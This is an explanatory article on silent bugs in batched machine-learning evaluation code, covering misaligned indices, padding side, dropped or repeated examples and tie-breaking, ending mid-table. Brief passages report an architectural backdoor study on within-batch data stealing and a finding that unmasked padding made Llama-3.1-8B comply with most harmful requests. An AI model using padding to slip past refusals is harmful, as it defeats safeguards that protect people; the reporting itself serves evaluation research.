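# Detecting misaligned indices and mixing between examples in machine-learning evaluation code

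## What does it mean for an evaluation to keep its examples separate?

A machine-learning evaluation runs a model on a collection of examples, compares each output with a known answer (the label), and summarizes the comparisons in a number such as accuracy. Interpretability research, which studies what a model computes on the way to its output, uses similar code, but that code saves or edits the model's internal values. Both kinds of code usually group examples into batches and run each batch through the model in one pass, because graphics processors can do many similar calculations at once. The code then separates the results and matches each one to the example it came from.

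Packing examples into a batch and unpacking the outputs can both go wrong without a crash. An output may be matched with another example's label, or one example's text may change the result for its neighbour. Programmers call this kind of error a silent bug, because the program finishes and prints a plausible but wrong number. Other batching mistakes do stop the program, which leaves no wrong result to publish. *Handling multiple sequences*, a lesson from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library of language models, opens with an example in which the code passes in a single sentence without first making it a batch of one and fails with an index error.

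### Three reviews in one batch

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the test set has three reviews: "loved it" (positive), "dull and far too long" (negative) and "not bad at all" (positive). The code loads the texts and labels and splits each text into tokens, the words or pieces of words the model takes as input. If each word is one token, the reviews have 2, 5 and 4 tokens.

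Rows of different lengths do not fit into a rectangular array, so the code adds filler tokens, called padding, to make every row as long as the longest. "Loved it" gets three fillers and "not bad at all" gets one, which makes an array of three rows and five columns. The dimension along which the examples lie, here the one of size three, is called the batch axis. It is "usually the first" dimension, according to PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025), the documentation for the data-loading tools of a common machine-learning library. By default, those tools also collect the labels into a separate array, in the same order as the inputs. Row 2 of the inputs and entry 2 of the labels then belong to the same review, but only their shared position connects them unless the programmer also stores an identifier with each one.

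The model has to ignore the filler, which isn't part of any review. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes its representation of each token partly from the other tokens in the row. To exclude the filler from this computation, the code also supplies an attention mask. The mask is an array of the same shape as the input, with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each position to ignore. An example in Hugging Face's *Glossary* pairs a sentence of 8 tokens with one of 19, so the shorter sentence gets 11 filler tokens, and its mask has 8 ones followed by 11 zeros.

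The model then runs and computes many intermediate values, called activations, which interpretability code records. Its final outputs are logits, which are raw scores for each possible class (or, in a model that writes text, for each possible next token). The logits below are invented for illustration.

| Review | Mask | Label | Logits (negative, positive) | Score (positive minus negative) | Prediction |
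|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loved it | 1 1 0 0 0 | positive | −1.2, 1.8 | 3.0 | positive |
| dull and far too long | 1 1 1 1 1 | negative | 1.1, −0.9 | −2.0 | negative |
| not bad at all | 1 1 1 1 0 | positive | 0.5, 0.1 | −0.4 | negative |

The code predicts the class with the larger logit, gives one point for each prediction that matches its label, and averages the points to get an accuracy of two thirds. The model itself misclassifies "not bad at all", so a correct evaluation should include that error.

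To state what "correct" means here, let $f$ be the model applied to one example on its own, and let $F$ be the whole batched pipeline, which takes $n$ examples and returns a list of $n$ outputs. The examples stay separate if

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n)_i = f(x_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Batching should save time without changing the results. The entry in position $i$ should match, up to rounding, what the model would produce for example $i$ alone, whether that output is a row of logits, a generated answer or an activation from a middle layer. If $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for example $i$ alone, $y_i$ is the example's label, and $s$ gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, the evaluation should report $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(f(x_i), y_i)$, which counts every example exactly once.

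### Alignment, independence and accounting

Alignment is the property that every output, label and record stands beside the example it belongs to. Suppose the code loses its place by one, so that each review receives the score of the review after it and the last receives the score of the first. The list (3.0, −2.0, −0.4) turns into (−2.0, −0.4, 3.0). Every number in the new list is a genuine output, computed from a single review. But "loved it" now counts as a mistake and "not bad at all" as a success, while accuracy is still two thirds. (A shift in the other direction gives an accuracy of zero, which somebody would probably look into.)

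Independence means that an example's output does not depend on the other examples in its batch. If the scores are back in their proper order but some step subtracts the batch mean of 0.2 from each, they become 2.8, −2.2 and −0.6. Each score still belongs to the right example, and no prediction changes. But if a scathing review that scores −3.0 replaces "loved it", the batch mean drops to −1.8, and the score of "not bad at all" rises from −0.6 to 1.4. Its prediction flips to positive although its text is unchanged. This is cross-example leakage, in which one example's content changes another example's output.

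Each value in the shifted list still depends on only one review, though it is the wrong one, so the value in position 1 changes when the second review changes. After the subtraction, each value depends on all three reviews, so only the subtraction violates independence. Anyone who works out the shift can put the saved outputs back in order without losing anything. Nobody can recover the original scores from the centred scores, because these always add up to zero, whatever the original mean was.

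Padding can make an example's output depend on its neighbours even when every row is in the right place. In a Hugging Face lesson, a sentiment classifier run on a two-token sequence gave the logits 0.5803 and −0.4125. When the same sequence was batched with a three-token sequence, padded with one filler token and run without a mask, the logits became 1.3373 and −1.2163. Adding the mask restored the original values. Leaving it out raised the model's confidence in the first class from about 73% to about 93%. The predicted class stayed the same, so accuracy would not have changed, but any measure of confidence would have. The error depended only on the neighbour's length, since any other three-token sequence would have added the same filler and produced the same wrong logits. This is milder than the mean subtraction, where the neighbour's content matters, but the equation still fails.

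An evaluation can also compute every output correctly and match it to the right example, yet still report the wrong number because it drops examples, repeats them or gives them the wrong weight. If the three reviews are run in batches of two, the last batch holds only "not bad at all". PyTorch has an option, off by default, that discards an incomplete last batch. The option is harmless enough in training, but here it removes the model's one mistake and raises accuracy from 67% to 100%. Keeping the small batch but averaging the two batch accuracies, 100% and 0%, gives 50%, because the single review in the last batch counts as much as the other two combined.

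Loading data with parallel worker processes adds more ways to miscount. When the dataset is a stream, each worker gets its own copy, and unless the programmer divides the work among them, they deliver duplicates. If two workers each deliver all three reviews, accuracy stays at two thirds, but the code counts six results instead of three, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Even when the stream is divided properly, examples can be lost. With 28 examples, batches of four and four workers, each worker receives seven examples, delivers one full batch and, if the option to discard incomplete batches is on, drops the other three. This loses twelve examples, whereas a single process would have delivered all 28. PyTorch's documentation warns that the library "can not detect such cases in general".

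### One property can hold while another fails

Alignment and independence need separate checks, even though a failure of either leaves a wrong value in some example's row. Debugging during the work for *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The study recorded activations from vision-language models, which take an image and a text together, to find out whether the activations carry information about both the scene in a picture and what the user wants to do. Two of the study's programs extracted activations for the same samples, but their results differed by as much as 370 units.

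One possible cause was that the other samples in a batch were altering a sample's activations. To test this, the researchers extracted the same 64 samples four times, once alone and then with three different choices of neighbour, one of them shuffled. The activations they checked were identical to the last bit in all four runs, at every layer they measured, so the neighbours had no effect on those samples. The error was in how the activations were saved. One program had collected them in one order and then reshaped the list as though it were in another, so almost every row of the saved file held the activations of a different sample and a different layer. The researchers had to recompute the measurements that relied on that file. Testing the batch could not show whether the file was correct, because the error occurred after the model had finished running.

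The same project also had an alignment failure that did not involve activations. Its code recorded which data was for fitting and which was for testing. One list had an entry for each comparison, and another had an entry for each sample, with two samples in every comparison. Several scripts joined the lists position by position using Python's `zip`, which stops at the end of the shorter list without raising an error. From the second row on, each comparison took its assignment from the wrong place in the longer list. Zhang and colleagues report that the effect on the numbers was modest, but correcting it reversed the paper's central conclusion about which of two screening methods did better. A scorer can therefore match every output to the right label and still use the wrong value for other information about the example, such as whether it was for fitting or testing.

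Security research makes the same distinction. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, consider a server that collects requests from several users, runs them as one batch and splits the output among them. They ask whether a model can violate non-interference, the requirement that each user's output depend only on that user's own input. They assume that the server's batching and routing work correctly, which is reasonable for their purpose, but this assumption is often weakest in research code. A model can satisfy non-interference while the code around it returns the answers in the wrong order.

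### Two kinds of leakage, and mixing on purpose

In machine learning, "leakage" usually means that information from the test data reaches the model during training and makes its score look better than it should. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts this problem into eight types and finds it across many sciences. It can occur even when the evaluation code keeps examples aligned and independent, as when a model has memorised the test set, and code can also scramble the outputs of a model without this contamination.

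Some dependence between examples is intentional. During training, batch normalisation rescales each activation by the mean and variance of the current batch, so each example's result depends on the others in the batch. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), which introduced the method, replaces the batch's statistics with fixed ones after training so that the output will "depend only on the input, deterministically". Dependence on other examples is therefore correct in training mode but an error in evaluation mode, and a test that only detects dependence cannot show which mode the programmer intended.

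A test therefore needs a statement of where separation should end and what counts as one example. An average combines examples on purpose, and so does a ranking measure, which is based on how often the model scores a positive example above a negative one. The equation applies only to the outputs that go into such a measure, not to the measure itself. In Zhang and colleagues' list of assignments, the confusion was between samples and pairs of samples, and either would have served as the unit if every script had used the same one. When a judge model compares two answers side by side, the example is the pair, and the verdict should depend on both answers but not on the next pair in the batch.

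## How do outputs and labels come to be paired with the wrong example?

When outputs and labels are matched only by position, they become mispaired if a step reorders, removes or repeats entries in one list but not the other. Such steps occur throughout the pipeline, from reading the files to averaging the scores. Most of the resulting errors can be fixed by giving each example an identifier at loading, keeping it with the example, and using it to match outputs to labels at the end.

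### Loading, filtering and shuffling

Suppose a folder holds twelve images, `img_1.png` to `img_12.png`, and a text file lists their labels in numerical order. A program that sorts the file names alphabetically reads image 1 first, then 10, 11 and 12, and then 2, because it compares the names character by character. Only the first image gets its own label. With nine images or fewer the two orders agree, so a trial run on a small folder would not show the error. A program that doesn't sort may also mismatch images and labels, since Python's `os.listdir` returns names in an arbitrary order. Storing the file name beside each label and looking the label up by name is safer.

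Removing a failed example from the outputs but not the labels shifts every later output, rather than scrambling the list as a wrong file order does. Suppose the second of five requests to a model fails, perhaps because the text was too long, and the code drops the output but keeps the label. The remaining outputs belong to examples 1, 3, 4 and 5, but the code pairs them with labels 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it joins the lists with Python's `zip`, as several scripts did in Zhang and colleagues' project, `zip` drops the fifth label without raising an error. Deleting the whole record, label included, or putting a failure marker in the empty slot keeps the lists aligned. Deleting the record excludes the failure from the average score, while a marker lets the researcher count it as a mistake.

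Shuffling the inputs and the labels separately breaks nearly every pair. vLLM, a program for serving language models, includes a tool for measuring how fast a server answers. In *Vllm bench serve Order of "generated_texts"*, a user who wanted to score the texts from this tool explained why they did not line up with the original data. The tool's loading code shuffles the prompts before sending them, which is harmless in a speed test because the answers aren't checked. The user listed three fixes: delete the two lines that shuffle, shuffle the original data with the same random seed, or replace the loading function with one that doesn't shuffle. The user thought deleting the lines was the least clean fix, because a vLLM update could restore them. Reusing the seed is also fragile, because it works only if both lists have the same length, and if a later version of vLLM stopped shuffling, the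 scoring code would shuffle the labels but not the prompts.

The score after such a shuffle depends on class balance. If a share $q$ of the labels is positive, a randomly chosen label matches a perfect model's prediction with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. With balanced classes this is 0.5, and somebody would probably ask why a good model scored no better than chance. When 90% of the labels are negative, it is 0.82, which looks like an ordinary result from a mediocre model.

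### Restoring the order after sorting by length

Evaluation code often sorts examples by length before batching them, to avoid padding short texts to the length of long ones. Afterwards, the code has to apply the inverse of the sorting order to put the outputs back in their original order, but it is easy to apply the sorting order itself a second time by mistake.

Three examples of lengths 5, 3 and 9, numbered from 0, have the order [2, 0, 1] when sorted longest first. If $f_i$ is the model's output for example $i$, the outputs arrive as $[f_2, f_0, f_1]$. Reading this list in the order [2, 0, 1] takes its last entry, then its first, then its second, which gives $[f_1, f_2, f_0]$.

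| Slot | Example that belongs there | Output on arrival | Sorting order applied again | Inverse applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | length 5 | $f_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_0$ |
| 1 | length 3 | $f_0$ | $f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| 2 | length 9 | $f_1$ | $f_0$ | $f_2$ |

Suppose the code sorts three examples into the order $p = [2, 0, 1]$. To undo the sort, it should put the first output in slot 2, the second in slot 0 and the third in slot 1. Applying the order a second time instead puts every output in the wrong slot. If $g$ is the list of outputs as they arrive and $r$ is the restored list, the correct step is $r[p[k]] = g[k]$ and the faulty one is $r[k] = g[p[k]]$. Both give a list of the right length that contains every output exactly once.

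A test with two examples cannot catch this error, because swapping two items twice puts them back. A test with three often misses it too, since four of the six possible orders are their own inverse. One of the four is [2, 1, 0], which sorting longest first produces when the test examples run from shortest to longest, as they might well in a quick test typed by hand. With ten examples in random order, only 9,496 of the 3,628,800 possible orders (about 0.3%) would hide the error.

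The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI for testing language models, has a class called `Reorderer` that puts outputs back in the requests' original order. It numbers the requests before sorting and keeps each number with its request. Its `get_original` function then correctly writes each output into the slot with that number and stops the program if any slot is empty. This check catches missing outputs, but it doesn't catch outputs that reach the function in the wrong order, because they still fill every slot.

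`Reorderer` can also pair outputs with the wrong prompts because of how it sorts requests. It groups requests that have the same sorting key, then gives every request in a group the content of the first. This is harmless if requests with equal keys are identical, for instance because the key includes the tokens themselves. But if the key were only the prompt's length, two different seven-token prompts would both reach the model as the first one. The second output would return to the correct slot but answer the first prompt. The programmers left a comment that the class needs an overhaul because of this grouping. An error trace in *Reproducibility error* shows that the harness's code for Hugging Face models batches text-generation requests with another class, `Collator`, so testing `Reorderer` alone would not cover those runs.

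Sometimes a program cannot return outputs to dataset order because it has no record of the order in which it processed the examples. fastai, a library built on PyTorch, has an option that should return predictions in dataset order. A user reported in *`RNNLearner.get_preds(DatasetType.Train, ordered=True)` does not work for `TextClasDataBunch`* that it failed on the training set of a text classifier. The loader for that set sorts examples by length with some randomness, and the program could not recover the resulting order. The loader also discards an incomplete last batch, so some examples had no prediction. The user worked around both problems by fixing the random seed and keeping the last batch. A reply suggested the simpler fix of using a second loader that goes through the same training examples unshuffled and in full.

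A batch can look out of order even when outputs are paired with the right examples. In *Data from dls.test_dl appears to be shuffled*, another fastai user saw that the batches listed texts in a different order from the source table, even with shuffling turned off, and worried that the predictions couldn't be matched to the rows. The user later found that the predictions came back in the correct order, although some other differences in the results remained unexplained. Checking alignment therefore requires looking at the final pairs of example and output, because batches may be reordered on purpose.

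### Collecting and joining the results

If code sends many requests at once and stores the answers in order of arrival, matching them to labels by position can pair them with the wrong examples. For example, if three requests sent together take nine, two and five seconds, the answers arrive in the order 2, 3, 1. The error may appear or disappear as the load on the server changes. Short answers tend to arrive first, so the mismatches aren't random, and a score that depends on length can show a pattern unrelated to the model.

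A function that is meant to keep results in order can have a bug that jumbles them. In *hyper messes up order of the results*, AlexDaniel reported such a bug in `hyper`, a feature of the Raku programming language that spreads work over several processors. In the example, `hyper` returned the numbers 0 to 9 unchanged but in a jumbled order that differed on each run. A developer fixed this by tracking a sequence number for each piece of work. According to a reply in *Does `Dataset.map(..., batched=True, batch_size=N)` save the original order?*, `Dataset.map`, a function in Hugging Face's data library, does keep the original order with several processes. The user who asked had also attached a request number to every output. One request could produce several embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), so the order alone would not have shown which embeddings belonged to which request.

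Another common mistake in a loop over batches is to use an example's position in the batch as its position in the whole dataset. With ten examples in batches of four, position 1 of the second batch holds example 5, counting from zero, but `labels[i]` with `i` equal to 1 returns the label of example 1. The code scores the first batch correctly and compares the outputs of the other two with the first batch's labels. Multiplying the batch number by the batch size and adding `i` gives the correct position, but only if all the earlier batches are full. The function that builds evaluation batches in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.collate_fn*, part of a library for training language models, avoids the arithmetic by taking an `idx` field with each example. Padding can cause a similar error within a row, where the code reads the output of the wrong token.

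Identifiers only help if they refer to the same examples in both tables. The fastai user who suspected shuffling had code that removes rows without a text before running the model, which leaves gaps in the row numbers. Suppose a table has rows 0 to 3 and the code removes row 1. Rows 0, 2 and 3 remain, and the model returns three predictions. If the code puts these in a new table, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and joins the two tables on the row number, row 0 gets its own prediction, row 2 gets the prediction for row 3, and row 3 gets none. A later step that drops rows with missing values would remove the only visible sign of the error. Renumbering the rows right after filtering prevents this, as does keeping a permanent identifier in its own column. The same precautions apply to files of saved activations.

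### Comparing arrays of different shapes

Even when the outputs and labels are in the same order, the comparison can pair each output with every label. Numerical libraries have a rule called broadcasting, which stretches arrays of different shapes until they match. It lets a programmer subtract one number from each of a thousand others without writing a loop. But suppose the predictions have shape (4,), a list of four numbers, and the labels have shape (4, 1), a column of four rows, perhaps because they came from a single-column table. The library treats the list as a row, stretches both the row and the column into 4-by-4 squares, and makes 16 comparisons instead of four.

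If the labels are [1, 1, 0, 0] and the model predicts all of them correctly, each label matches two of the four predictions. Eight of the 16 comparisons succeed, and a perfect model scores 0.5. A model that predicts [0, 0, 1, 1] and is wrong every time also scores 0.5. If $p$ is the share of positive predictions and $q$ the share of positive labels, the reported accuracy is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

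The formula doesn't depend on which examples the model got right. It equals the average accuracy after randomly shuffling the labels, so under this formula a perfect model also scores 0.82 on a test set with 90% negatives.

Broadcasting can reverse a ranking of models by error. With the same four labels, the mean squared error of the perfect predictions is 0.5, because half of the 16 differences are 1 or −1. A useless model that always outputs 0.5 gets an error of 0.25 and appears better. Flattening both arrays and checking that their shapes are equal before comparing them prevents this. Checking only the number of entries would miss the problem, since both arrays have four.

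### Dropped, repeated and misweighted examples

*TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for time-series forecasting models, which predict the future values of a series from its past, reports that test code often discards the last batch of examples if it is incomplete. The paper calls this the "drop last" trick. In one example, the test series comes from ETTh2, a dataset from an electricity transformer, and has 2,880 time steps, with forecasts of 336 steps. Batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 cause the code to discard the last 17, 49 and 113 examples respectively.

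They then tested three forecasting models on ETTh2 at several batch sizes with the trick turned on. Each column below gives the errors at one batch size, and lower errors are better.

| Model | Batch of 1 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 0.412 | 0.408 | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.383 | 0.374 |
| PatchTST | 0.420 | 0.414 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.348 |
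| DLinear | 0.487 | 0.483 | 0.473 | 0.454 | 0.436 | 0.425 |

A batch size of one drops nothing, so the first column covers the full test set. PatchTST's error falls by 17% between the first column and the last, and FEDformer's by 9%. FEDformer is the best of the three at batch sizes of 1 and 32, and PatchTST is the best from 64 upwards. A researcher could therefore change which model ranks first by changing the batch size, which should affect only speed.

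The errors always fall because the examples aren't discarded at random. Test examples are normally in time order, so the discarded ones come from the end of the series. A series of 2,880 steps gives 2,545 forecasts of 336 steps, and a batch size of 512 would discard the last 497, almost a fifth of them. If the table refers to the same set-up and changing the batch size had no other effect, PatchTST's mean error on the discarded examples was about 0.72, twice its error on the rest.

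The practice spread through shared code. *SparseTSF* (2024), which introduced a very small forecasting model, traces the bug to the code of the 2021 forecasting model Informer and gives results both with the bug and after a fix. SparseTSF's average error on ETTh1, a related dataset, was 0.394 under the old test code and 0.406 after the fix. The difference is small, but the old number would move SparseTSF from third place to first in a comparison that Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) reproduce in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* The errors on ETTh1 in that comparison are 0.403 for PhaseFormer, 0.404 for TimeBase and 0.406 for SparseTSF.

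Ait Yahia and colleagues also checked the test code in the official repositories of sixteen such models in September 2026. Five still dropped the last batch by default, not counting one that predates the bug report. One of the five is xPatch, whose developers openly keep the practice so that their numbers match published baselines, and separately report results without it. S-Mamba's code has the same setting but loses nothing because it tests with a batch size of one, so a search for the setting alone would have wrongly flagged it.

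According to *XCTFormer* (2026), which presents another forecasting model, many older works dropped the last batch in order to avoid a different error, the extra weight that a small batch gets in an average of batch averages. If batches of 4, 4 and 2 examples have mean losses of 1, 1 and 2, the plain average of the three is 1.33, but the mean over the ten examples is

$$\frac{4 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2}{10} = 1.2.$$

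Dropping the last batch gives 1.0, which here is further from the true value than the incorrect result it was meant to avoid. *XCTFormer* keeps all the batches and weights each by its size, as many recent works do.

When batch losses are combined, each batch's mean loss has to be weighted by the number of units it was averaged over. In *Evaluation loss depends on batch size*, a user whose model assigns a class to each token found that the evaluation loss changed with the batch size while accuracy and recall did not. An incomplete last batch could not fully explain this, because a batch size that divided the test set evenly still gave a different loss from a direct calculation. Nobody in the thread established the cause, but unequal numbers of tokens per batch could explain it. Suppose one batch has two short sentences with 10 tokens in total and a mean loss of 2, and another has two long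 sentences with 40 tokens in total and a mean loss of 1. Weighting by sentences gives 1.5, but the mean over all 50 tokens is 1.2.

For some measures, averaging over batches can give the wrong value even when the batches are weighted by their number of examples. One such measure is precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Suppose two batches are the same size. In the first, the model makes one positive prediction, which is correct. In the second, it makes nine, of which three are correct. The two precisions average 0.67, but only four of the ten positive predictions are correct, so the precision over both batches is 0.4. The code should collect all the predictions first and compute the measure once.

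Running an evaluation on several processors can add examples. PyTorch's `DistributedSampler` gives each process the same number of examples, and by default it repeats some from the start of the list to make the division even. With ten examples, four processes and no shuffling, it hands out twelve:

| Process | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8 |
| 1 | 1, 5, 9 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 7, 1 |

Examples 0 and 1 now count twice. If the model fails on only these two, its measured accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.67, and if it fails on only two others, its measured accuracy rises to 0.83. Joining the four lists end to end also puts the outputs out of order. Cutting the joined list to ten entries gives the right count but keeps both copies of example 0 and drops example 7. Storing each result in the slot for its example number restores the order and removes the duplicates, because the second copy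 overwrites the first. The lm-evaluation-harness has a function that assigns documents in the same rotation without repeating any, so the four processes would get three, three, two and two.

### Ties in a list that starts with the correct answer

Code can also inflate a score by always putting the correct answer in the same position. A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, such as (Paris, capital of, France). To test whether a model can fill in missing facts, researchers hide one part of a known triplet, have the model score every candidate, and record the rank of the correct one. They often summarize the ranks as the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank, which is 1 if the correct candidate always comes first.

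In *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) examined several neural models that scored surprisingly high on one dataset without matching gains on another. The evaluation code for some of these models put the correct candidate at the start of the list and then sorted by score. A stable sort keeps tied entries in their original order, so the correct candidate ranked first in every tie. A model that gave every candidate the same score would therefore get a perfect result. With about 14,500 candidates and ties broken at random, the same model would have a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.0007.

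Exact ties are rare for most models. For ConvE, an older model, Sun and colleagues found that an average of 0.002 wrong candidates tied with the correct one. But the averages were 125 for ConvKB and 197 for CapsE, and in one example 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates tied with the correct one. If no other candidate scored higher in that example, the correct one would rank first under the old code and around 4,261st on average with random tie-breaking. The ties came from a common step in neural networks that replaces negative values with zero. This step set 87% of the values to zero in ConvKB and 92% in CapsE, so the rest of the model received the same values for many different triplets.

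The researchers then ran the models with the correct candidate at the start of the list, at the end, and in a random place. These are the mean reciprocal ranks on the dataset FB15k-237:

| Model | At the start | Random place | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

Changing where the correct candidate is placed among tied candidates takes CapsE from far ahead of RotatE to less than half RotatE's score, with no change to either model. Sun and colleagues recommend placing it at random, because putting it last lowers a model's score as unfairly as putting it first raises it. Random placement added almost no noise over five runs. *MLMLM* (2020), which presents a language model for the same task, also uses random placement, although its model did not have the problem with ties.

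On a second dataset, WN18RR, CapsE scored 0.415 whether the researchers put the correct candidate at the start or in a random place, so a check on that dataset alone would have missed the problem. Moving the correct candidate also doesn't detect scores inflated for other reasons. KBAT, another model in the study, had a published score of 0.518 on FB15k-237. After the researchers fixed a separate bug that had let test data into its training, KBAT scored 0.157 wherever they put the correct candidate.

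## How does padding make a batch return the wrong token's output?

A language model produces an output at every position in a row, including the padding, and evaluation code often needs only one of these outputs. If the code picks the wrong position, it reads the right example's output for the wrong token. The correct position depends on whether the padding is to the left or right of the text, so code that works for one side can return the wrong output for the other without raising an error.

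Most current language models are decoder-only, so each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The code therefore has to read the logits at "all" to find out how the model would continue "not bad at all". The logits one position earlier give the model's continuation of "not bad at". A classifier built on such a model usually reads the last token too, because only that token's representation depends on the whole text.

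### Finding the last real token

Let $T$ be the padded length of a row and $L$ the number of real tokens in it, with positions numbered from 0. Right padding puts the $T-L$ fillers after the text, so the real tokens occupy positions 0 to $L-1$. Left padding puts the fillers first, and the real tokens occupy positions $T-L$ to $T-1$. The last real token is therefore at $L-1$ with right padding and at $T-1$ with left padding. For the three film reviews, $T$ is 5:

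| Review | Real tokens | Last real token, right padding | Last real token, left padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| loved it | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| dull and far too long | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| not bad at all | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Code that reads position $L-1$ of a left-padded row reads $T-L$ positions too early. In "not bad at all" it reads the output at "at", and in "loved it" it reads the output at a filler. It lands on a filler whenever at least half the row is filler, and on an earlier word in other padded rows. The longest row has no filler, and neither does an example run alone, so in both cases $L-1$ equals the correct index, $T-1$.

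In a right-padded batch, reading the output at position $T-1$ returns a filler token's output for every row shorter than the longest. In *The effect of padding_side*, a user of Hugging Face's forum asked why right padding spoiled the generated text even though the code supplied an attention mask. The user stepped through the library's `generate` function and found that it takes the logits from the last position of every row, even if that position holds filler. The mask stops real tokens from attending to filler, but the model still computes an output at each filler position. A reply quoted the official advice to pad on the left, because language models aren't trained to continue from filler.

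The same mistake may explain the results reported in *Different model.generate() predictions between batched and unbatched/padded token inputs*, where users of OPT, an older family of models, got very different text when they ran inputs in a batch than when they ran them one at a time. The posted code doesn't set a padding side, and Hugging Face's tokenizers pad on the right by default. One user noticed that only the output for the longest example, which had no padding, was nearly normal. Nobody in the thread confirmed the cause.

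*Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, by ManasVardhan and raushan, later made Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline choose left padding automatically. It also fixed the warning about right padding, which used to appear whenever a row ended in the filler token. This caused false alarms for models such as Qwen3, where the filler token also marks the start or end of a text. The check now uses the mask when there is one.

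Library code has also made the opposite mistake. To find the last real token, many of Hugging Face's classifiers counted the tokens that weren't padding and subtracted one, which is the formula $L-1$. Rocketknight1 (2025) corrected this across the library in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*, but missed BioGPT. Sun fixed BioGPT in the same way in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*, and explained that with left padding the old code had read an earlier token and returned "silently wrong logits and loss".

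A formula based on the mask works for both sides. If $m_j$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for a filler, the last real token is at

$$\max\{\, j : m_j = 1 \,\}.$$

With right padding, the mask for "loved it" is 1 1 0 0 0, so the last real token is at position 1. With left padding, the mask is 0 0 0 1 1, so that token is at position 4.

The padding side matters less for encoder models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to all the others. According to *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025), either side works for them. But classifiers built on BERT usually read the first token, which is at position 0 with right padding and position $T-L$ with left padding. Code that always reads position 0 would therefore read a padding token in a left-padded example.

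### The mask and the position numbers

Reading the right position doesn't help if the model has processed the wrong tokens. Suppose the code pads "loved it" on the left but builds the mask for right padding. The mask 1 1 0 0 0 then marks two fillers as real and hides both words of the review. For "not bad at all", the mask 1 1 1 1 0 marks one filler as real and hides "all".

Leaving the filler unmasked can also do a lot of damage. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately marked the filler as real text and put between 1 and 128 filler tokens before prompts to ten language models. With four or more, the text from two Llama 2 models and one small Qwen model became much worse, while the Gemma models were much less affected. Llama-3.1-8B refused most harmful requests when there were fewer than 32 filler tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them when there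 were 128. A safety evaluation that omitted the mask could therefore make a model look far more dangerous just because each batch contained one long prompt.

The model also takes a position number for each token, and these numbers have to account for the padding. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, adds a learned vector to each token according to its position number. If the code numbers the array's columns from 0, the words of a left-padded "loved it" get numbers 3 and 4 in a row of length 5, but 7 and 8 in a row of length 9, so the model receives different input for the same text.

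Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and ran each on the same texts under different conditions, such as other batch sizes and padded lengths. Changing only the padded length altered about 10% of the predicted labels, more than any other condition. All of these changes were in the left-padded classifiers based on GPT-2, where about one comparison in five gave a different label. The labels from the right-padded classifiers based on BERT didn't change.

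Left padding alone did not cause the problem. A left-padded Qwen3 model kept all its labels. The model uses rotary positions, a method that depends on the distance between tokens, so shifting every token by the same amount makes no difference apart from rounding. When Kasa and colleagues numbered only the real tokens, from 0 to $L-1$, the effect of padding disappeared.

*Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) gives a formula for these numbers, which in terms of the mask is

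$$\text{pos}_j = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{k=0}^{j} m_k - 1\right).$$

The position number for position $j$ is the count of real tokens up to and including $j$, minus one, with a minimum of zero. For the mask 0 0 0 1 1, the running count is 0 0 0 1 2 and the position numbers are 0 0 0 0 1. The two real tokens get numbers 0 and 1, as they would without padding. The padding tokens also get 0, but the mask hides them.

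Position numbers can go out of date during generation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model determines how many to keep. Some rows gain more tokens than others, so the code has to adjust the padding after every round. If a batch's padded length grows by $d$ and a row gains $a$ tokens, the number of padding tokens in that row has to change by $d-a$. For example, a row with three padding tokens loses all of them if it gains four tokens while the padded length grows by one. The code then has to recompute the position numbers from the new mask.

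### Llama 3.2: accuracy falls when the batch size rises

*Performance of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on RWKU Utility General (MMLU) and Reasoning*, another post on Hugging Face's forum, probably shows the $L-1$ error in an evaluation. Like the reports on Gemma below, it is a user's first-hand account, not a controlled study. The user tested a small model from Meta on parts of RWKU, a benchmark for methods that remove knowledge from a model. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy was 47.3% at a batch size of 1, close to the published figure, and 29.7% at a batch size of 4. On reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 11.0%.

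For each question, the code read the logits at position `length - 1`, where `length` was the number of real tokens according to the mask. It then compared the logits for the letters A, B, C and D and chose the largest. The user posted the values for one batch of four prompts, and for three of those prompts run alone:

| Real tokens | Position read | Logits for A, B, C, D in the batch | Logits for A, B, C, D alone | Letter in the batch | Letter alone |
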